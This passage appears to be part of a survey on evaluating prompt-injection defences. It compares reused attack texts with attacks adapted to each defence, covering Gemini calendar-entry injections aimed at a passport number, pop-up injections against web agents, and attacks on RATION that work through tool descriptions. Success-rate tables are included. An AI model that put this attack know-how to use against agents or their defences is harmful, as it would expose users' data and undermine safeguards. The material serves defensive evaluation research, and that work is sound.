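Meta-SecAlign is also a favourable case for a reusable algorithm. Like adversarial training for images, it changes the model's weights but adds no filter or second run for the attack to get past. The goal was a single known word, so the loss could be computed without a judge. The new algorithm wasn't always the best, even on undefended models. On Llama-2-7B, one of the three models used to develop it, its average loss was 4.49, against 3.05 for a tuned version of GCG.

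*Claudini* treats this kind of automated research as a way to adapt attacks, and recommends it as the minimum test for new defences. In another experiment, agents developed attack algorithms directly on a safety filter from OpenAI, using one harmful request. The best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, while the best existing method reached 48%.

### Old attack texts on a new Gemini

Shi and colleagues compared reused injections with ones adapted to each defence. They optimised injections against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and tried them on eight defences, then repeated the optimisation with each defence in place. They did this with three attack methods, and the adapted injections did at least as well as the reused ones in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

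In the other eight, the old texts did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that something like gradient masking is the cause. An evaluator should therefore try both the old texts and a search run on the defence itself, since the search doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. On a set of 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. Shi and colleagues ran their attacks again to create new texts for Gemini 2.5. These are the results for a scenario in which the attacker tries to obtain a passport number through a calendar entry:

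| Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, which expands and prunes a tree of candidate texts | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, in which one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which tries out random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable, because the 18% covers many texts and several tools, while the 94.6% is for the best text in one scenario. With email instead of a calendar, TAP reached 53.6%.

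Rerunning an attack algorithm wasn't always enough either. All three algorithms worked almost equally well on Gemini 2.0 in this scenario, but an evaluator who ran only Beam Search on Gemini 2.5 would have found no weakness.

### Refined and replayed attacks on agents

Two studies from late 2026 examined whether attacks on agents can be reused against different defences. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse websites in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their attack pages show a harmless-looking pop-up whose button starts a download or leads to a page the attacker controls. They compared fixed pages with pages that a language model had refined for each defence, using a description of the defence and feedback from up to ten attempts.

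One type of agent reads the page's code as well as a screenshot, and the other sees only the screenshot. The averages cover eleven defences for the first type and ten for the second:

| Defence | Code and screenshot: fixed | Refined | Screenshot only: fixed | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
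| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of the defences barely reduced the success of the fixed pages, so refinement could increase it only a little. Refinement made a large difference for the few defences that had worked against them, most of all SnapGuard. An evaluator who used only the fixed pages would have correctly rejected most of the defences but greatly overrated SnapGuard.

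Zhang and colleagues then reused the refined pages, unchanged, on two other agents with the same defence in place. Average success rates were 84% to 95%, but the test included only pages that had already worked on the first agent in at least two of three runs. The test shows that a page can work on several agents, but because the defence stayed the same, it doesn't show that a page refined for SnapGuard would defeat DeAction. The researchers add that their success rates aren't upper limits, because a longer search might find more successful attacks.

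Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, did change the defence. RATION sets limits for each task, such as who may receive an email and how many tool calls the agent may make. They optimised attacks against RATION and replayed the same texts on an undefended agent and on seven other defences. These are some of the results, from tasks in telecommunications:

| Attack | No defence | MELON | DRIFT | Tool Filter | RATION |
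|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack from the benchmark | 42.3% | 34.6% | 40.9% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| Written by hand for RATION | 9.0% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| PAIR, an automated attack, optimised against RATION | 64.5% | 56.6% | 57.2% | 24.1% | 12.0% |
| Search optimised against RATION | 42.2% | 40.4% | 38.0% | 14.5% | 15.7% |

The replayed texts often worked better against the other defences than against RATION, for which the attacks had created them. Against MELON and DRIFT, they succeeded almost as often as against the undefended agent. They succeeded much less often against Tool Filter, but with that defence the agent completed only 16.2% of its users' tasks under the static attack, compared with 80.6% without a defence.

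A text can therefore work against a defence that the text's creator never considered, especially if that defence is weak. Adapting an attack to one defence can also make it worse in general. The handwritten attack, for example, did worse than the static one everywhere, including on RATION.

Du and colleagues found that the successful attacks on RATION mainly exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools, which their threat model assumes an attacker can't change. When they restored the original descriptions before each run and repeated the attacks, PAIR and the search each succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Which success rate applies to a real system depends on who can edit its tool descriptions.

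The replayed attacks show only the minimum vulnerability of the other seven defences, because none of the attacks was optimised against them. The replayed search texts succeeded against MELON 40.4% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 71% to 95% of the time when they ran it directly on MELON. The two studies used different tasks and models, which may explain part of the gap.
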